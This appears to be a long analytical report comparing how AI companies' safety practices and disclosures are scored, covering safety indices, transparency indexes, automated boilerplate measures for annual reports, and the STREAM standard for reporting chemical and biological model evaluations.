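Companies did worst on the security of model weights. The abstract gives an average of 17 per cent, but the results section gives 22.9 per cent because it includes three marks that Palantir received by default. Five other companies earned eight of the 48 available marks, or 17 per cent, and Palantir's three bring the total to 11. The lower figure is better because it counts only marks for which the researchers found evidence.

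Default marks also inflate the best result, an average of 92 per cent on watermarking and other ways to trace AI-made content. Companies whose models don't produce images or sound got all four marks automatically. The eight companies that the commitment applied to averaged 84 per cent. Seven of Palantir's 14 marks were for promises that the researchers thought did not apply to it. It would have been better to leave indicators that don't apply to a company out of its total.

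### Does a zero mean silence or inaction?

A zero means only that the researchers did not find sufficient evidence. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the main objection to this scoring method, which is that seven of the eight commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent insider threat programme, say nothing about it and get the same zero as a company with none. The researchers reply that the commitments were public and prominent, and that companies could probably disclose more without any downside. This is a good reason for companies to publish more, but it does not show what companies that publish nothing are doing.

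Companies scored better where they had promised to publish. They earned 64 per cent of the marks for the sixth commitment, which promised public reports, and about 41 per cent for the other commitments, leaving out watermarking and Palantir's default marks on security. This is only a partial test, but it is the result one would expect if many of the zeros on the other commitments reflected companies' silence.

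But most of the marks for public reporting were easy to get. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which also helps advertise them, and 15 listed prohibited uses. Only five published safety evaluations that covered severe risks, and only five published the results of adversarial testing. The objection is much weaker here, because the companies had promised these reports. They might be excused because the promise covered dangerous abilities only as far as it was responsible to disclose them, or because, for the first seven signatories, it applied only to models more powerful than the best of mid-2023.

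Later evidence suggests that many of the zeros on weight security went to companies that had security measures but had not disclosed them. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used information requested from companies as well as information its researchers found themselves. It reports that 8 of 13 companies disclosed measures against the theft of their models, and it attributes the improvement over the White House study to new disclosures that the index prompted. The two studies cover different companies and use different criteria, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the companies more likely described security they already had than built it for the index.

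A company can also score zero on an indicator because the scorers missed something it had published. Wan and colleagues tested this for six companies by having an AI agent repeat their search. On average, the agent found more than the team on 13 of each company's 100 indicators and less on eight. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so experts had to check its work.

So a company with a low score on weight security may still protect its models well, but the public can't tell whether it does.

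### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), now in its fourth edition, relies much more on judgement. The institute is a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and arranged it under 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts in AI and its governance then graded the companies.

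Each reviewer read the evidence, organised by indicator, for the domains closest to their expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain instead of scoring each indicator, and weighed the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, and averaged them, first across reviewers and then across the six domains.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Answered the survey |
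|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

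(The report's text gives OpenAI a C+, but the grade boundaries it uses for the other companies make 2.28 a C.)

The order of the top three seems fairly robust. If one converts the published letter grades back into numbers and leaves out any single domain, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stay in that order. The gap of a hundredth of a point between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud is not meaningful. Readers can't tell how far the reviewers disagreed, because the institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential.

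Unlike the White House study, the index uses evidence that companies don't control. Its current harms domain includes outside benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), lawsuits and news reports. Reviewers criticised xAI over reports that its Grok model had produced sexual images of people, including minors. They cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety in their assessment of Meta.

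A few indicators depend on a company's views as much as on its practices. One records whether the company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. A developer could test its models thoroughly and still reject that proposal, so readers who do not share the institute's view of the risks may want to rely more on the domain grades.

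The institute also treats missing disclosures differently. It left the protection of model weights out of the index because companies rarely disclose enough to judge it. This avoids counting silence as failure, but it also means that poor security doesn't lower a company's score.

### How unverified survey replies enter the grades

In April 2026 the institute sent all nine companies a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai replied, but xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

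The survey replies affect the grades because staff add them to the evidence that reviewers read, marked as coming from the survey. They probably matter most for governance, where three of the four indicators concern whistleblowing, the subject of 16 survey questions. Only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, but reviewers still had evidence to grade for Google DeepMind and Meta, which had given details in the survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline.

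Answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators of information sharing. Another is whether a company has filed a Hiroshima report. Anthropic filed one in 2025, mostly by linking to its own website.

The institute does not verify the replies. It writes that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and must assume that official reports are truthful. A false reply that nobody contradicted would therefore count as evidence and could raise a grade.

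The four companies that did not reply to the survey hold the bottom four places, but not replying had little direct effect on their scores. If a reviewer weighed the ten information-sharing indicators equally, replying could add at most about 0.07 to the overall score. That could move only Alibaba Cloud past Z.ai, though it could also have lifted xAI, which was 0.05 short of a D-, out of the failing grades. Replying doesn't guarantee a good grade, since Z.ai replied but got an F for governance, below Alibaba Cloud's D-. Three of the four companies had also published no safety framework, which surely lowered their scores more than the missing survey did.

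Candour can even count against a company. Only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of its external testing related to its internal use of models, and it indicated that the testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use". The report recommends that OpenAI assess these risks before broad internal use. That is sensible advice, but the other companies avoided the same criticism by not disclosing their own timing.

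### Scoring the promises in safety frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They considered only the frameworks, and not model reports or research papers, partly because big companies publish more of these and would gain an advantage.

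The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent. One criterion is that the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths for biological risks or as economic damage for cyberattacks. Firm commitments ("we will") score higher than discretionary ones ("we may consider").

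Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33 and G42, based in Abu Dhabi, with 24. Meta scored 21, Google DeepMind 20 and Cohere, in last place, 8. The median was 18 per cent. All 12 companies scored below 25 per cent on defining the risk they would accept, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. The researchers describe the criteria as an aspiration, so 34 per cent does not mean that Anthropic does a third of what is necessary.

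G42 came third, but the researchers note in a footnote that SaferAI helped write G42's framework. Help from the people who design the test gives a company an advantage over companies without it. The score may still be fair, and anyone can check it because the researchers published their quotations and reasoning for all 780 scores.

Stelling and colleagues say they score whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is any good. A company that sets a danger threshold far too high can still get credit for having one. They also don't check whether companies keep their commitments. They note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing in its framework to share evaluation results. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that they had assessed, so the scores are out of date for at least one company. Reviewers for the Future of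 Life Institute thought the new version weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause development.

### The Transparency Index and its fall in 2025

Wan and colleagues measure disclosure itself. Their index, which first appeared in 2023, gives a company one point for each of 100 kinds of information it discloses. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about misuse. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for six others. Two people scored each item independently and agreed 89 per cent of the time.

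IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history. Writer and AI21 Labs, which also sell mainly to businesses, got 72 and 66. Anthropic got 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney shared last place with 14.

The index also shows how often companies support their safety claims with evidence. Twelve of the 13 companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only four evaluated risks before release and published the results with the model. Only three published evidence that their safeguards worked. IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat its risk evaluation. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, an overlap that can inflate scores. These marks record only whether a company published such material; it is harder to judge whether a given test supports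 the company's conclusion.

The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but the researchers had changed most of the test, so the fall doesn't by itself show that companies became much more secretive. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the other 36 were revised, split or merged. Some became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Stanford University (2025) reported the fall with "this change in criteria in mind".

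The 2025 edition also added Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which scored between 14 and 32. Without them the average is about 49, so the new companies account for roughly half of the fall. This comparison is still imperfect, because the 2024 average included five companies that the researchers did not score again.

Some of the decline was probably real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also cooperated less. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74 per cent of the companies it contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with only 30 per cent in 2025. But IBM's and Writer's scores rose significantly under the stricter rules.

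Ten of the companies that the researchers contacted, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, did not take part and got no score. One said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. Six others, including Anthropic and xAI, also submitted no report, but the researchers scored them anyway because they considered them too important to leave out. So a company that didn't submit a report might get a low score, a middling one or none.

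### Where the rankings agree

The table compares companies that at least two of the projects scored. The last column counts only the Transparency Index's ten indicators on risks and on safeguards built into the model.

| Company | Wang and colleagues | Future of Life Institute (out of 4.3) | Stelling and colleagues | Wan and colleagues (out of 100) | Risk and safeguard indicators (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
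| Anthropic | 80% | 2.66 | 34% | 46 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 83% | 2.28 | 33% | 35 | 7 |
| Google | 77% | 2.01 | 20% | 41 | 3 |
| Meta | 67% | 1.32 | 21% | 31 | 1 |
| Amazon | 67% | not scored | 18% | 39 | 5 |
| IBM | 53% | not scored | not scored | 95 | 9 |
| xAI | not scored | 0.65 | 16% | 14 | 0 |

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Google and Meta in all three projects that focus on safety. Google ranks above OpenAI in the full Transparency Index, but the order reverses on the ten indicators about risks and safeguards. Among the companies in the table, xAI has the lowest score in every project that assessed it.

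IBM's position varies most. It did well on transparency partly because it earned all 34 points for training data, computing power and other resources, while Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each earned three at most. Those disclosures are useful to customers, copyright holders and researchers, but most reveal little about whether a company tests for dangerous abilities.

Small differences in score depend on the weights. In the ratings of safety frameworks, Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point because it does much better on governance. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead. Meta is one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but that order would reverse if risk treatment counted double. Rankings also depend on reviewers' judgement. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks, but its reviewers placed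 Google DeepMind above Meta. The two projects assessed the companies at different times, so updated frameworks may explain part of the difference.

OpenAI and Anthropic are one mark apart in the White House study. Anthropic missed one mark because its policy discussed access controls without specifically tying them to model weights, though another scorer could reasonably have awarded the mark.

The broad agreement is also weaker evidence than agreement among four independent studies would be. Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the White House study and the Transparency Index, and the institute borrowed from SaferAI. All four projects also depend heavily on what companies publish, so a large company that writes a lot about safety has an advantage in most of them. Anthropic and OpenAI do seem to disclose more about safety than Meta and xAI, but the rankings don't show whether Anthropic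 or OpenAI is more careful.

### Writing more without doing more

A company could raise most of these scores by writing more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that "companies themselves control their scores by deciding what information to publish". OpenAI would have scored three percentage points higher if it had published one sentence mentioning an insider threat programme for its AI models, even if the programme already existed or barely functioned.

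The Transparency Index shows how much a company's score can depend on what it writes. Wan and colleagues sent each company its draft scores and invited a response. After the companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures, the average score rose by almost ten points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Nearly a quarter of the final average came from this stage. Some of the score changes corrected the scorers' mistakes, and a few came from applying the criteria more consistently. But few companies could have changed how they build and test models in the weeks they had to respond.

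This is not a flaw in a transparency index, because the index measures disclosure and the public gets more information. It becomes a problem when readers treat the score as a measure of safety.

Safety frameworks are even easier to improve on paper. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company that adopted the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would score 54 per cent, three times the median. The text is already public, so a good drafter could assemble most of it in a week. Keeping the promises would be much harder, and SB 53 now makes it risky for large developers to publish promises they do not intend to keep.

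The Future of Life Institute's grades are harder to raise in this way, because the reviewers also see evidence from other sources. For example, Meta's whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well on quality, but reviewers marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and for other cases of suppressing dissent. Reviewers can make such corrections only when a journalist, court or employee has exposed the gap between policy and practice. That seldom happens on subjects such as internal testing, so reviewers have little besides the company's own account.

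The reverse problem is just as serious. A company that improves its safeguards but writes nothing about them gains almost nothing in any of these rankings. Wan and colleagues offer a partial remedy for gaps that a company cannot fill. A developer that rents its computers and does not know how much energy they used can still earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that has the figure. Wang and colleagues propose that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and suggest that companies report on each one, for example six months after signing. Scorers would then have a better reason to treat silence as a failure, because the company would have promised to report.

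## Measuring generic language in company reports by software

People can score a dozen or so AI companies by hand, but thousands of listed companies now write about AI in their annual reports. To study that many documents, researchers use software that counts phrases, names or changes in wording, or they ask a language model to rate each passage.

American public companies must file a yearly report called a 10-K, which has a section on the most significant risks to the company or its securities. A false or incomplete filing can lead to private lawsuits, action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or criminal charges, according to *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025). In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 requires companies to describe their principal risks. Official guidance asks them to make that description specific to the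 company, but it is not binding, according to *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026).

Each company still decides whether AI is one of its main risks, but regulators sometimes object to vague wording. An SEC official once told Eagle Materials, which makes building materials, that its note on a pension risk was "too broad and generic", and that he could not see why the risk would be unique to the company.

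### Three measures from accounting research

Accounting researchers tried to measure generic wording long before AI became a common subject in annual reports. Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2015), in *Textual analysis and international financial reporting*, looked for four-word phrases that are extremely common in reports from a company's home country. They left out phrases that companies probably use because a regulation requires them. A report's boilerplate score is the percentage of its words that are in sentences with at least one of the remaining phrases. Suppose "can be no assurance" is such a phrase, and a 210-word report contains this invented sentence:

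> There can be no assurance that our safeguards will stop every attack, and in March 4 of 50 test attacks succeeded.

All 21 words count as boilerplate, including the test result. If no other sentence contains a common phrase, the report scores 10 per cent. Lang and Stice-Lawrence recognised this problem, but their conclusions stayed the same when they stopped counting sentences with informative numbers. They studied more than 15,000 companies in 42 countries, and such errors matter less in a sample that large than in a judgement of one report. They also found that boilerplate fell when companies had to adopt international accounting standards, which is encouraging for regulators.

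*The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) counts specific details instead. Its software finds the names of people, places and organisations, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divides the number of these items by the number of words in the risk section. For example, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two items in nine words and scores 0.22. The vaguer version, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier", scores zero.

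Accounting students rated how specific 95 risk sections were, as a check on the software's scores. The correlation between the ratings and the scores was 0.51, so the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in the ratings. The scores are accurate enough to compare large groups of companies, but not to rank two similar ones.

For safety reports, the measure has a worse problem, which is that plain counts do not belong to any of the seven categories. Compare two invented sentences:

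> On 3 March 2026, our London office hosted a safety workshop with Microsoft.

> Four of the 50 dangerous requests got past our filter.

The sentence about the workshop contains a date, a place and an organisation, and scores 0.23. The test result scores zero, though it would score higher if the company wrote "8 per cent". A fabricated date scores the same as a real one. Hope and colleagues acknowledge assuming that companies may withhold details but do not publish false ones.

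They also found that companies with more to lose from informing their rivals, as measured by research spending, wrote less specifically about risk. Verrecchia's model of costly disclosure predicts this, and AI developers spend heavily on research.

A third approach compares a company's text with what it published the year before. In *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms’ Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (2011), Brown and Tucker studied the section in which managers discuss the company's results. If a company has changed a great deal and this section has hardly changed, the section probably tells readers little. Their score is a variant of cosine similarity, which compares how often each word appears in two texts:

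> similarity = sum of (count in text A × count in text B) ÷ (√ sum of squared counts in A × √ sum of squared counts in B)

Texts that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and texts with no words in common score 0. For example, "None of the attacks succeeded" and "Four of the attacks succeeded" share four of their five words, so their similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5), or 0.8, even though the second reports a much worse result. If a company replaces "We test every model" with "Each system undergoes evaluation", the similarity is 0, although readers learn nothing new.

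Even so, the measure has some validity, because companies that had gone through larger economic changes rewrote more of their text, and share prices moved more after filings with more rewriting. Brown and Tucker also found that companies changed their text less and less over a decade, even as it grew longer. Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence report in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017) that 10-Ks became longer, more repetitive and fuller of boilerplate between 1996 and 2013. 10-Ks were therefore already becoming more generic when companies began to discuss AI risk in them.

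### How the AI Risk Observatory rates a passage

These measures count words and ignore what sentences mean. A language model can take account of meaning, but it is harder to check why it gave a particular rating. Jaworski and Sutton used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to classify passages from 9,821 annual reports, published between 2020 and early 2026 by 1,362 listed UK companies. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, sponsored the work.

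A keyword filter first picks out passages that contain at least one term from a fixed list, which includes "machine learning", "ChatGPT" and "chatbot" but excludes general terms such as "data analytics". The software extracts each passage with two paragraphs on either side, which produced 24,189 passages. Some had nothing to do with AI, because water companies use "ML" for megalitres, for example, and some directors have a law degree called an LLM.

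In the first stage of classification, the model labels each passage by topic. The labels cover the company's own use of AI, risks from AI, AI suppliers and harm that AI has already caused, and a passage can have several of them. The model marks other passages as general or as not about AI. A passage gets the risk label only if it attributes the risk to AI, so mentioning AI in one sentence and cyberattacks in the next is not enough.

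In the second stage, the model assigns each risk passage to one or more of ten categories, such as cybersecurity or regulation. It also rates the passage's substance and how directly the passage attributes the risk to AI. The table shows the substance scale, with examples from the study and results for the 643 reports from 2025 that mentioned AI risk.

| Level | What the passage contains | Example | Share of reports |
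|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate | Nothing specific | "AI is a rapidly evolving technology that may impact our business" | 11.0% |
| Moderate | An area of risk, but no concrete response | "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" | 78.5% |
| Substantive | A specific risk and a concrete response, such as a named control, budget or deadline | The company has set aside £5 million to make three high-risk systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a given quarter | 10.4% |

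Jaworski and Sutton conclude that AI disclosure is rarely pure boilerplate, but this depends on what they counted as boilerplate. Almost any company that uses AI could publish their "moderate" example unchanged, which would make it generic in the sense used here. Their instructions to the model also include "AI could displace workers in our sector" in a moderate example. If such sentences count as generic, the generic share is far higher than 11 per cent.

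The top level, "substantive", doesn't require evidence either, so a passage rated substantive may be an unsupported claim. The £5 million statement is specific enough to be false, but it doesn't show that the company spent the money or that the systems now comply. Another example in the instructions reports a 23 per cent fall in fraud losses without explaining how the company measured it.

### One report in ten

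Of the 1,561 reports from 2025, 643 (41.2 per cent) mentioned AI as a risk. The study rated 67 as substantive on AI risk, which is 4.3 per cent of all the reports and 10.4 per cent of those that mentioned the risk.

In 2020, 2.8 per cent of reports mentioned AI risk, and 0.3 per cent discussed it substantively. The gap between the two figures has since grown from 2.5 to 36.9 percentage points, as many more companies have begun to write about AI risk. Among reports that mention it, the substantive share has stayed between 10 and 12 per cent since 2023, so the wider gap doesn't show that companies have become vaguer.

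The share of reports with at least one substantive passage is probably higher than 4.3 per cent, because each report gets the level that most of its risk passages have. A report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones, for example, counts as moderate. If there is a tie, the report gets the higher level. The researchers don't give the share with at least one substantive passage, but anyone could work it out from their published ratings of individual passages.

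They also counted documents rather than companies, and some companies filed the same report in more than one format. This hardly affects the main result, since 41.6 per cent of companies mentioned AI risk in 2025.

Companies seem to write more concretely about how they use AI than about risk. Among reports that described the company's own use, the study rated 33.8 per cent as substantive. But the standards differ, because a company can reach the top level on use by naming a system and describing what it does, while on risk it must describe both the danger and its response to it.

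### How well the ratings match human judgement

The researchers compared the model's labels with one person's on 474 passages from 30 reports by 15 companies. The person found that 101 of the passages described a risk from AI. The model found 97 per cent of these (its recall), or about 98 passages. 82 per cent of the model's risk labels were correct (its precision), so it also wrongly labelled about 22 other passages as risk.

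That is fairly good for tracking a trend. The label for a company's own use of AI is less reliable, with a precision of 57 per cent, and all 40 passages that the model labelled as harm were mistakes. A single false positive can make a report that never mentions AI risk count as one that does. Counting only reports with a passage that explicitly attributes the risk to AI lowers the 2025 figure from 41.2 to 30.3 per cent. The keyword filter causes false negatives, because it misses companies that write about "intelligent systems" without mentioning AI.

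The person and the model agreed only weakly on the ten risk categories, scoring 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is the number of categories that both chose divided by the number that at least one chose. If the person chose only cybersecurity and the model chose cybersecurity, regulation and reputation, the score would be one third. Jaworski and Sutton think that many of the model's additional categories were valid. Even if they are right, rankings of the categories deserve caution.

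The test used only passages from large companies' reports published in 2023 and 2024, so it does not show how well the model handles small companies or earlier years. Only one person labelled the passages, so it also does not show how much two careful readers would have disagreed. The researchers rechecked the passages where the person and the model differed. This can correct the person's mistakes, but it leaves errors that both made and may bring the final labels closer to the model's.

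More importantly, the researchers do not report comparing the model's ratings of substance with a person's. They acknowledge that the line between moderate and substantive is subjective and that an expert might draw it differently. If the model rated only a tenth of the moderate reports one level too low, the correct number of substantive reports would be about 117 (18 per cent of those that mention AI risk) rather than 67.

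It is reasonable to believe that most UK reports on AI risk lack a concrete response, but not that the true figure is exactly 4.3 per cent. For half of the 643 reports to be substantive, the model would have to have underrated about 255 of the 505 it rated moderate.

### American filings

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues examined more than 30,000 10-Ks from over 7,000 companies. The share that mentioned AI in the risk section rose from 4 per cent for 2020 to 43 per cent for 2024. Most filings for 2024 came out in early 2025, and the 43 per cent is close to the UK figure of 41.2 per cent for reports published that year. The American figures come from a keyword search. The researchers checked 385 matches by hand, and all but two were about AI.

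They also read the filings of 50 companies closely. These were the ten largest American technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 that had just begun to mention AI as a risk without describing it as part of their business. Two researchers independently sorted 444 sentences by type of risk and agreed on 82 to 95.5 per cent of the labels, depending on the type. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.60 to 0.82.

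The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risks from AI and eight on competition, but only five on risks to society such as fraud, bias and loss of privacy. This is partly because the law requires companies to disclose risks to themselves and their investors, so a company can comply fully without mentioning harm to other people.

The researchers report that boilerplate was common in all three groups. Meta, for example, wrote that "there can be no assurance that the usage of AI will enhance our products". A few companies were more candid. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, warned that neither its sponsor nor the companies it invests in "can fully validate" how AI systems turn inputs into outputs.

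But the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure boilerplate systematically. Although they counted to reach the 43 per cent figure, their finding about vague language is a judgement from reading 50 companies' filings. It agrees with the UK result but does not provide a second estimate of how common generic wording is.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues at MIT (2026) took up the simpler question of whether a company publicly acknowledges a given AI risk at all. They studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company, sustainability reports, and statements of AI policy or principles. A language model, GPT-5.2, compared passages with a list of 24 risks, and a human reviewer then decided whether each company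 acknowledged each risk.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none of the 24 risks. The researchers estimate that the same is true of 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 (margin of error 54 to 70 per cent). Companies in the top 100 mentioned discrimination most often (41 per cent), followed by weapons and cyberattacks (35 per cent). None mentioned that power could become concentrated among those who control advanced AI, or that companies racing each other could neglect safety. Experts ranked both among the most severe risks in a separate survey by the same group.

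Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI models. Eleven of these acknowledged discrimination as a risk, but only two acknowledged misalignment, meaning that an AI system acts against the goals of its designers or users. This comparison may be unfair to the developers, because the researchers excluded model cards, where developers are especially likely to discuss misalignment. The sample also lacks OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, which were not listed on a stock exchange when the researchers drew the sample in December 2025.

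A company could be counted as acknowledging a risk without being specific. One passage that counted, from an Intel document on responsible AI, warns that people can manipulate language models into writing phishing emails. It describes language models in general, not a danger from Intel's own systems. So the 68 companies that acknowledged a risk include some that revealed little about themselves.

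Seventy-one of the top 100 companies reported some mitigation, meaning an action to reduce AI risks. Only 68 acknowledged any of the risks on the list, so at least three reported a mitigation without acknowledging a listed risk. Saeri and colleagues had planned to record which risk each mitigation addressed, but dropped this because companies rarely gave enough detail.

This makes it hard to judge whether a mitigation is adequate. A company that writes "humans oversee our AI systems" might have staff who review rejected loan applications for bias, or an engineer who gets an alert when a server fails. The researchers recommend that reporting frameworks ask companies to match each mitigation to a risk. Even version 2.0 of the Hiroshima questionnaire does not ask for this.

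The MIT team tested its software more thoroughly than the Observatory tested its own. Several people independently labelled passages from a random sample of 500, and the researchers compared how well the model agreed with people to how well people agreed with each other. Kappa for whether a passage acknowledged any risk was between 0.64 and 0.88 for the model and a person, and between 0.43 and 0.72 for two people. The model did at least as well as a second human reader would have. The lowest score between two people shows that readers can disagree about what counts as acknowledging a risk even when they share written instructions.

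Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the study and reviewed its design, and some of MIT's other funders were in the sample. The researchers say none of these funders influenced the results. They also asked the companies for corrections and missing documents. Of the 173 that received the message, 16 replied.

### From wording to practice

Software can show that a company has not mentioned a subject, or that its wording would fit any other company equally well, but it can't establish the facts behind the wording. For example, after checking the model's labels by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of 9,821 reports described an incident in which AI had caused harm. They think this almost certainly reflects where companies report incidents rather than how many occur.

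When a report doesn't mention a risk, the omission is as hard to interpret as a zero on a checklist. Of the 20 reports from 2025 by data infrastructure companies, 18 did not mention AI as a risk, although 11 described using AI.

Jaworski and Sutton offer several explanations for vague wording. Annual reports may be a poor place for detail, or companies may not yet have much AI risk management to describe. Some may mention AI mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Others may fear that a specific statement will scare investors or help someone sue them. Any of these companies could write "we continue to monitor AI risks", and a better language model could not distinguish between them from that sentence.

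New rules may help to separate some of the explanations for vague reports. For financial years that begin in 2026 or later, the UK Corporate Governance Code requires boards to declare whether their most important internal controls worked. It does not specifically require them to discuss AI, but a board that must make this declaration has more reason to find out which AI controls the company has. If its report is still vague, it is less likely that the company has nothing to describe.

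As with checklists, companies can raise these scores just by changing the text. A writer who knows how Hope and colleagues' measure works can add names and dates, and one who has read the Observatory's published instructions can mention a committee and a quarterly review.

The ratings are still useful for deciding what to read. Few people could read 1,561 annual reports, but one analyst could read the 67 the Observatory rated substantive. An investor or regulator could then ask those companies for the records behind their budgets, deadlines and audits.

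## Whether published test results support the safety conclusions

Annual reports rarely contain safety test results, but a model report can contain dozens. Companies use these results to support safety claims, such as that a model cannot meaningfully help a beginner make a biological weapon. A score doesn't support such a claim by itself, because it takes several steps to get from one to the other. A company can publish many scores and still leave out one of these steps.

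Suppose a company makes that claim because its model scored 40 per cent on 100 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. (The case is invented.) A reader would need to know about seven things:

- Threat: who might do harm with the model, and what they would need help with. Here it is a beginner who can find instructions but fails at the laboratory work.
- Test: whether the questions measure that kind of help. Troubleshooting questions might, but questions from a textbook probably wouldn't.
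- Elicitation: the prompts, tools and training that testers used to bring out the model's full ability. A model that had no tools, or refused a third of the questions, may be able to do much better.
- Score: the result and its margin of error, which for 40 per cent on 100 questions is about ten points either way.
- Baseline: a comparison score that gives the result its meaning. If expert virologists average 22 per cent, 40 is alarming, and if they average 80, it is reassuring.
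- Threshold: the score that the company would have treated as dangerous, and whether it chose that score before the test.
- Conclusion: how the company got from this test, and any others, to its judgement about the model.

Low scores are easier to interpret than high ones. If the testers got the model to perform close to its best, and a beginner would need the tested skill, a low score is good evidence that the model can't help a beginner much. A high score on written questions doesn't show that the model would be much use in a real laboratory. But a company that reports a high score and still calls the model safe must have some other reason for that conclusion, which readers need to see.

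### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, August 2025) turns steps like these into a checklist of 28 criteria in six groups. The team consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before publishing it.

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a model report should include |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat that the test relates to; an example question and answer |
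| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; how often human graders agreed |
| Elicitation | 3 | The exact version of the model; which safeguards were on |
| Performance | 3 | The average or best score; the margin of error |
| Baseline | 5 | Who the human experts were and how the company recruited them |
| Interpretation | 5 | The overall conclusion; what would have overturned it; notable disagreements about the results |

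At most 23 of the criteria apply to any one test, because some are alternatives. For example, three apply only if people graded the answers, and three others only if an AI model did. An assessor gives partial credit if the report contains certain minimum details and full credit if it also contains most of the details on a longer list.

The standard covers only benchmarks about chemical and biological dangers, not red-teaming or experiments that measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. It also grades the reporting rather than the test, so a company could earn full credit for clearly describing a bad test. This is less of a weakness than it sounds, because readers need a clear description to discover that a test is bad.

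If some details are too dangerous to print, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish a statement from that body.

### Three reports from 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The companies published the reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM came out, so they could not have written them to fit it.

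For most tests, two of the three researchers separately compared the report with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one did this for Gemini, because time was short. All three then reviewed every judgement together and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalizing them.

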